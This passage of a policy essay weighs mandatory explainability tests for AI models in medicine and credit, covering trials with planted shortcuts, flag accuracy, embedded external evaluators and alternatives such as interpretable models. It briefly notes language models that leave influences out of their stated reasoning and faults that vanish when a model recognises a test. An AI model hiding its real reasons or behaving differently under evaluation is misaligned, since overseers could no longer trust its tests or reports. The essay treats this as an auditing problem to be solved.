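A method can also do badly on this check with tabular data. In a test on breast cancer data, Bordt and colleagues found that the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. An examiner who got this result should choose another method or other settings. If the method passes, the examiner still has to find out whether it can detect faults.

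To check whether heat maps can reveal which classifiers rely on an irrelevant mark, the examiner could train 20 classifiers on X-rays in which a mark appears mostly on the scans of pneumonia patients. The marks should vary in position, size and brightness, and some should be subtle, such as a slight change in contrast. The examiner would train another 20 classifiers on X-rays in which the same marks are equally common among sick and healthy patients, so the marks don't help predict pneumonia. This second set of X-rays needs to include the marks because heat maps sometimes highlight a mark that the model ignores.

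The examiner then swaps the marks to confirm that the faulty models use them and the clean ones do not. The people who apply the method should not know which models are faulty.

Suppose the method flags 18 of the 20 faulty models and 3 of the 20 clean ones. The estimated detection rate is 90% and the estimated false-alarm rate is 15%. Both estimates are uncertain because so few models were tested, with 95% intervals of about 70% to 97% for the detection rate and 5% to 36% for the false-alarm rate.

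### What a flag means

These rates do not directly give the probability that a flagged model is faulty, which also depends on how common faults are. If p is the share of submitted models that are faulty, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

The table applies this to 1,000 submitted models, assuming that one in ten is faulty.

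| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 225 flags (40%) are correct. If a flag meant automatic rejection, the regulator would ban 135 sound models to stop 90 faulty ones. Some of those sound models might diagnose patients better than the available alternatives.

If half of the models were faulty, 86% of the flags would be right, compared with 6% if one in a hundred were faulty. A regulator will not know the share of faulty models when the scheme begins, and can only estimate it from the faults that later tests confirm.

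The small trial also leaves the share of correct flags uncertain. If one model in ten is faulty, that share is only 18% at the unfavourable ends of the two intervals and about two thirds at the favourable ends. A trial with 200 faulty and 200 clean models and the same rates would narrow this range to between 31% and 48%, but the examiner would have to train 400 models.

If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, only 10 of the 775 unflagged models, or 1.3%, are faulty. If the method found only half of the real faults, 50 of 815 unflagged models would be faulty, or about 6%. A certificate should therefore list the kinds of fault the examiner looked for, rather than state that the model has none.

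### From a flag to a confirmed fault

Once the method has passed its trial, the examiner applies it to the submitted classifier. The examiner should draw the cases at random from the hospitals' records, because a supplier who chose them could leave out the revealing ones. If a shortcut affects 5% of decisions, a random sample of 60 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one affected decision (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). If it affects 1%, the examiner needs about 300 cases for the same chance. Somebody still has to notice the shortcut, so the people reading the maps need software that groups similar maps and a warning about possible shortcuts.

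Suppose several heat maps are brightest at the corner where one hospital places its token. The examiner erases the token, pastes it onto scans from healthy patients, and makes changes of the same size elsewhere in the image for comparison. The supplier's claim is false if erasing or adding the token shifts the predicted probability by more than the agreed 2 percentage points in more than 1% of scans, and the comparison changes do not. The examiner then no longer needs the heat maps as evidence, and the supplier can repeat the experiment.

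A second test of this kind makes the findings much more reliable. Suppose the swap confirms 95% of the real faults and 5% of the false alarms, and its errors are unrelated to those of the explanation method. Of the 225 flagged models, about 86 faulty ones and 7 clean ones would remain. About 93% of the confirmed findings would be right, compared with 40% of the flags.

If erasing the token changes nothing, the flag may have been a false alarm, or another cue, such as the style of the image border, may carry the same information. The examiner should remove both the token and the other cue before clearing the model. The examiner can also rebalance the training set so that each hospital contributes the same share of sick patients, retrain the model and check whether it still depends on the token. If it doesn't, the supplier can use the same method to repair the fault.

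Not every confirmed dependence is a fault. A doctor may have to decide whether a model should use the patient's position in the X-ray, and a lawyer may have to decide whether a bank is allowed to use an input that correlates with ethnicity. The regulator should penalise confirmed behaviour rather than suspicious explanations, as with a language model's written reasoning.

### Reporting and repeating the test

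The report should contain the original claim, the settings, the detection and false-alarm rates with their intervals, the number of cases, and the outcome for each flag. It should list confirmed faults separately from flags the examiner could not confirm. The catalogue requires developers to document every criterion they miss and to classify the remaining risks as negligible, acceptable though not negligible, or unacceptable. In a mandatory test, the regulator would have to classify these risks, since a developer would rarely call its own product unacceptable.

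A result applies only to the model the examiner tested. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that explanations can become less reliable when a model changes during operation. They require developers to set a schedule for repeating the checks and thresholds for corrective action. Retraining can also trigger a review. For these reviews, they prefer recent data from actual use over the original test data, because patients and equipment may have changed. Developers must also watch for outside changes, such as new laws or better explanation methods.

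Repeating all nine steps after every small update would be excessive. If the supplier retrains the same type of network on a few months of new X-rays, the examiner could explain a fresh sample of cases and repeat the swaps that mattered before. A new type of network needs a new trial with planted faults.

### Trade secrets and publication

A test with planted faults requires the training code and data, which suppliers often regard as trade secrets. The companies that build the largest AI models have recently negotiated access with outside evaluators. These evaluations mostly cover dangerous abilities and safety practices, not explanation methods, but they raise the same confidentiality problems.

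OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it uses outside assessments to validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. In June 2026, it gave the non-profit evaluator METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's raw chain of thought. According to METR (2026), OpenAI also provided a "railfree" version of the model and answers to a questionnaire about risks. The raw chain of thought would be valuable in an explainability test too, because models often mention a hint in their reasoning but omit it from the final answer. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. A mandatory test could not give the supplier this power over the report.

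Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The company argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow, pre-agreed categories, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

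An explainability method such as a heat map can work on one network architecture and fail on another. If the test report could not name the architecture, outside experts could not judge whether the examiner had chosen a suitable method.

Redaction can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the post, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR was uncertain about that interpretation because much of the redacted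 evidence had several plausible readings.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, in negotiating such agreements, had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. The measures under discussion included having company staff observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second measure would protect secrets but make it harder for an examiner to compare models from different suppliers. One person told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

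A law could reduce this conflict by giving the examiner and the regulator full access, while the public version omits trade secrets and lists what is missing. Customer data need not leave the supplier. In a project with Banque Internationale à Luxembourg, researchers from the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) evaluated the bank's conversational AI for fairness and robustness. They ran all the tests inside the bank's secure systems and had no access to customers' conversations or data. An explainability test could use the same arrangement, with the examiner's software running at the bank and only the results leaving it. For heat maps or individual refusals, the examiner would still need to look at some cases, perhaps with names and other identifying details removed.

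### Who chooses and pays the examiner?

Sizov reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks. The comparison is useful, but a bank examiner works for the supervisor and has legal powers, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it evaluates. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. In a mandatory scheme, the regulator could assign an examiner from an approved list so that suppliers could not seek out a lenient one.

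Payment creates a similar problem. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but an examiner can also depend on that company for fees. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. A regulator could collect a fee from every supplier and pay examiners from the common fund, whatever their findings.

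Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The money covers much more than explanations, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour and tests of safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

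For an ordinary classifier, the cost depends mainly on training the 40 trial models. This comes to $20,000 if each training run costs $500, but $40 million if each costs $1 million, and few suppliers could then afford the test. In that case, the examiner could plant faults by giving copies of the finished model a little extra training, as Sheshadri and colleagues did to make their 56 language models. This is much cheaper, but such faults may be easier to detect than natural ones.

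Explaining the real cases mostly takes time, 50 hours for 300 cases at ten minutes each. Regulators could save money by reusing a trial for several products built on the same network, or by sharing the kind of software that Project Noor is developing. They could also reserve the full procedure for models that can do serious harm. A bank's loan model might then need all nine steps, while a model that sorts the bank's internal mail might need none.

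## Should such tests be mandatory?

The case for mandatory explanation tests is strongest for models in which a hidden shortcut could do serious harm. Even then, they should be required only alongside tests of the model's behaviour, because explanation tests alone would miss too many faults. Some critics would require interpretable models instead, and others would rely on evidence that a model performs well. Each alternative works for only some kinds of model.

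### Reasons and the right to contest

Supporters usually start with the person affected. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions, but an applicant who doesn't know why the bank refused has little basis for contesting the refusal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that some legal scholars derive a right to explanation from this right to contest. Vredenburgh's influential 2022 defence of the right to explanation bases it on "informed self-advocacy", to which contesting decisions is central. A white paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE adds that opaque credit scores cause problems for supervisors as well as for lenders and their customers.

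Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, doubt that the usual explanation methods help people to contest decisions. A loan applicant who accepts a refusal as correct wants to know what to change before applying again, but one who thinks it was a mistake needs evidence of the mistake, which is harder to get from an explanation. For example, LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. This odd result suggests that the model misjudges somebody with a similar application, but it doesn't show that the bank was wrong about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues reach the same conclusion about counterfactual explanations and Anchors.

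They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank to reverse its decision, given its own aim of lending to people who will repay:

- Other models with equally good support disagree about the applicant.
- The bank holds incorrect data, and the correct data would change the decision.
- The bank overlooked a fact that would have outweighed the rest.

An explanation can still help an applicant find incorrect data by showing which records to check. When the bank's file wrongly lists a large debt, the applicant can find the error more easily if the letter gives debt as the reason than if it gives late payments.

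Few applicants could train a rival credit model, but a supervisor's examiner could. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 datasets and finds that models of different types can make equivalent predictions but produce different feature attributions. It criticises audits that report one model's SHAP values without checking whether the explanation would differ for another accurate model. For the applicant, though, a rival model that approves the loan is much better evidence than one that also refuses it but yields a different explanation.

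Explanations can also discourage people from contesting decisions. A press release on ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes research in which explaining how the AI worked raised trust in court rulings and made people less inclined to appeal. That is welcome when the ruling is right, but if it is wrong and the explanation is unfaithful, someone may give up an appeal they should have won. Anyone who supports a duty to explain therefore has a reason to support testing the explanation method.

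### Technical explanations and legal reasons

A more basic objection is that these methods produce the wrong kind of explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" when companies give them to consumers, because the company formally complies but the consumer learns nothing useful. A bank customer might hear, for example, that income carries half the weight in the model overall, although credit history decided their case.

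Górski compares the bank to a court. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them. Repeating an expert witness's conclusion is not enough, but nobody expects the judge to describe which neurons fired during the hearing. In Górski's view, a bank that relies on a credit score owes its customer the same kind of justification.

Other legal research supports this view. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study that showed current explanation methods to legal experts, found problems with the explanations' clarity, their content and how far they helped people exercise their rights. The experts' overall attitudes still ranged from sceptical to optimistic. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) had examined European law for the requirements that explanations should meet. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber have since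 reviewed the literature meant to connect law with explainable AI. They found that most of it fails to do so, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

A bank can write a legal justification for almost any decision. If its network refused an applicant because of their postcode, the bank could still send a well-argued letter about income. Górski suggests that a language model, constrained by a layer of logical rules, might draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, but acknowledges that such models produce false statements. Even if the model added no errors, the justification would be no more accurate than the explanation it was based on. Górski's criticism is therefore a good reason to rewrite the letters that banks send, but the explanation methods behind them still need to be checked.

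### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Supporters also argue that behavioural tests can't cover every future case. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulation by testing works only with a causal theory that links test results to later performance. Physics provides this theory for crash tests. The force on a car is its mass times its acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, where the forces are smaller. Drug trials rely on similar knowledge, such as how the right dose depends on body weight. Deep learning has no such theory, so a regulator cannot tell which test cases would represent the rest.

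Their example is a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. Suppose every dangerous request in the official test contains the word "help", and none of the safe ones do. A toy that refuses any request containing "help" would pass, but it might answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". A longer test would not solve the problem, because developers who keep revising a model until it passes tend to produce one that fits the test's quirks.

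Testing a model on a random sample gives some assurance without any theory of how the model works. A model that handles a few hundred randomly chosen X-rays correctly probably fails on few others from the same source. But this assurance doesn't extend to X-rays from other sources, such as a new hospital with different equipment. A regulator would need a theory for those cases.

Explanation methods don't currently guarantee how a network will behave. A heat map describes one image, and the impossibility theorems show that a complete and linear attribution may not reveal how the model would respond even to a small change in that image. Stanovsky and colleagues also think that interpretability research falls well short of the guarantees regulators need. Mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour would be better, but they are intractable for large models.

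An explanation can, however, suggest a hypothesis. If the word scores for the toy highlighted "help", the examiner could write dangerous requests without that word and watch the toy answer them. This would give the examiner a small causal theory of the toy that predicted failures on many untried requests, though it would not rule out other failures.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose regulating uses of AI instead of models. For dangerous uses, such as medical devices and border control, a person would have to oversee the AI and answer for the result, however well the AI did on tests. Games and spam filters would carry warning labels. Their proposal relies heavily on the overseer, but the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues often followed a biased model even when its explanations exposed the bias. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that overseers could become a "rubber stamp"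 but leave that problem to future research. Until someone solves it, human oversight can't replace testing.

### Interpretable models instead

Rudin (2019) would avoid post-hoc explanation altogether. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, people could use it instead of the model. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation, built by a different system with different logic. If a bank decides applications with a formula as simple as s = 2ab + c, an examiner can see that it doesn't include postcode, and the applicant can dispute the formula itself.

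How much this reduces accuracy depends mainly on the data. Rudin holds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on carefully prepared tables with meaningful columns, such as income and late payments. Several results fit this view. The linear regression and random forest that Bordt and colleagues compared on diabetes data mostly agreed. No neural network reached the final group in the experiments by Spieker and colleagues, although the combinations of decision trees that did are also hard to read. Górski reports that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough.

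None of these results gives a regulator a general figure for how much predictive performance is lost by requiring explainable models, and the official sources disagree about whether any is lost. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites the European Banking Authority for the view that more complex models may perform better but are harder to explain. It also cites a report in which Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute doubt that complex models always predict better. The paper also mentions constraining a credit model's logic during training, with the aim of improving both its predictions and its interpretability.

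A lender would therefore have to compare the models on its own data. For a bank with 200,000 applications a year, a model that is half a percentage point less accurate would make 1,000 more wrong decisions, including refusals of people who would have repaid.

Interpretable models are harder to build for images and free text. A single pixel has no meaning that a person could put into a rule, and Stanovsky and colleagues point out that compressing a large network into a smaller one reduces performance and still leaves a model too complex to understand. For X-rays and general language models, a rule that allowed only interpretable models would at present amount to a ban. A ban might be right for some uses, but legislators should then defend it as a ban and count the patients who would miss out on a better diagnosis.

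A readable model can also be unfair, for example if it uses length of residence where that is a proxy for ethnicity. Readability doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies language models that explain why a fully readable set of rules denied a request. If the request broke two independent rules, an explanation may correctly name only one of them, and the person who fixes that problem will still be refused.

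### Validation instead of explanation

The main alternative to explaining a complex model is to ask for evidence that it works. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) call this validation, which they define as ensuring that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They consider it cheaper and more practical than explanation for systems such as deep networks, and give the example of a medical diagnostic tool that produces trustworthy results although nobody can explain them. They also warn that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations.

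People often make this argument about medicine, where doctors have long used treatments before anyone understood them. They prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it works. Most patients would probably prefer an accurate diagnosis that nobody can explain to a wrong one that comes with a good explanation.

The weak point is what counts as validation. The text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained would have passed validation on its benchmark, although it was never given an X-ray. In a drug trial, researchers give patients the drug and measure what happens to them. The equivalent for an image model would be a trial in several hospitals where doctors intend to use it, with follow-up to find out which patients had pneumonia. Even that could miss a shortcut that works in every participating hospital, as the patient's position did in both COVID-19 datasets that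 DeGrave and colleagues used. Monitoring after launch would reveal such a shortcut once it stopped working, but by then some patients would have received the wrong diagnosis.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel don't want validation to replace explanation completely or become an excuse for opacity. They say developers should invest in explainability where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant. Their proposals include validation before and after launch, independent evaluators for high-risk systems, publicly funded test data and liability for harm.

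The practical disagreement with supporters of explanation tests is mostly about priorities. It makes sense to test performance first, because a regulator can reject a failing model without knowing why it failed. An explanation test is more useful for a model that passes, since the examiner wants to know whether it passed for the wrong reasons.

### Exceptions for complex models in finance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe how a supervisor might allow a model that nobody can fully explain. They wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the BIS, but the views are their own. Most of the limits they list for explanation methods are familiar, such as unfaithful or unstable explanations and the lack of an accepted measure of correctness. They also warn that an explanation may not hold for a wider population.

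Under existing guidance, a complex model in an important role will probably get a high risk rating, which brings stricter requirements. This is awkward because the least explainable models then have to meet the highest standard of explainability.

For critical decisions, they suggest that supervisors could require either an inherently explainable model or sufficiently informative explanation methods, probably several of them. Developers might also have to justify a complex model by comparing its performance with simpler models' in various scenarios. A model that fell short of the explainability standard could get a waiver if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, the gap in explainability was limited, and the supervisor had considered how risky its use was.

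The waiver would come with safeguards. A bank might have to test often whether the model's outputs stay consistent, let outsiders repeat the tests, strengthen human oversight and install circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. If a flaw could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank should be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

Models that set a bank's capital need tighter limits. Capital absorbs losses, and a bank whose model estimates lower risks can hold less of it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow complex models for only some types of risk and exposure, or apply a stricter output floor, which limits how far a model can reduce the capital requirement. In a simplified example, the standard method requires €100 million, the bank's neural network calculates €60 million, and the floor is 80% of the standard requirement. The bank must then hold €80 million,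 so an error in the network can reduce the requirement by at most €20 million.

The floor is attractive because it limits the damage even if nobody understands the model. It works for a sum of money, but no similar floor exists for a missed case of pneumonia or a wrongful refusal. Among the other safeguards, a weekly stability test could miss a classifier that recognises hospitals by their metal tokens, because the classifier may do so very consistently. The paper also doesn't define "significantly better" or a "limited" gap in numbers, and banks would have an interest in generous definitions.

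### What each option would catch

The table compares four possible rules. A behavioural test here means any test that uses only inputs and outputs, including outside trials, swapped inputs and comparisons between groups.

| Rule | Credit model | Medical image model | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation tests only | Can catch reliance on an unexpected input; can miss an input with a score of zero, or unequal approval rates | Can catch compact marks such as a metal token; can miss faint cues spread across the image | Can catch bad reasons that the model mentions; can miss those it omits |
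| Interpretable models only | Catches forbidden inputs and strange rules; can miss permitted inputs that stand in for race | Amounts to a ban | Amounts to a ban |
| Behavioural tests only | Catches unequal approval rates and the effect of any input the examiner changes; can miss combinations nobody thought to change | Catches poor results at the hospitals in the trial; can miss shortcuts that work at all of them | Catches faults that the test prompts bring out; can miss rare triggers and faults that disappear when the model recognises a test |
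| Combination | Can miss a dependence that no explanation suggests and no examiner suspects | Can miss a faint cue that works at every hospital in the trial | Can miss an influence that the model never mentions and nobody tests |

Combining the tests catches the most faults, but it costs the most and raises the most false alarms. If a sound model has a 5% chance of failing each of three unrelated tests, it has a 14% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95³). A regulator who combines tests therefore has even more reason to confirm each suspected fault by changing the input before acting on it.

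The best combination depends on the kind of model. For credit, it seems reasonable to expect an interpretable model by default, because these models often lose little accuracy on tabular data. Examiners would still compare approval rates between groups. A lender could use a neural network instead if it showed a clear benefit on its own loan applications and the explanation method had passed a trial with planted faults.

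For medical images, the trial at new hospitals should come first. An explanation test is worth adding if its method has found planted marks in tests on the same type of network, because it may point to a shortcut that works at every hospital in the trial. If no method passes that check, the regulator has to decide whether the model's benefit to patients justifies the remaining risk, perhaps with closer monitoring.

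A general language model has too many uses for one test to cover. A regulator could instead require each company to test the model on the task the company uses it for. Companies should rely mainly on behavioural tests, since these were the most successful in the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues. The model's written reasoning and its activations can suggest further tests. A bank could also avoid much of the problem by using an interpretable model to decide on the loan and the language model only to draft the letter. An examiner would then only have to check that the letter gives the reasons the interpretable model used.
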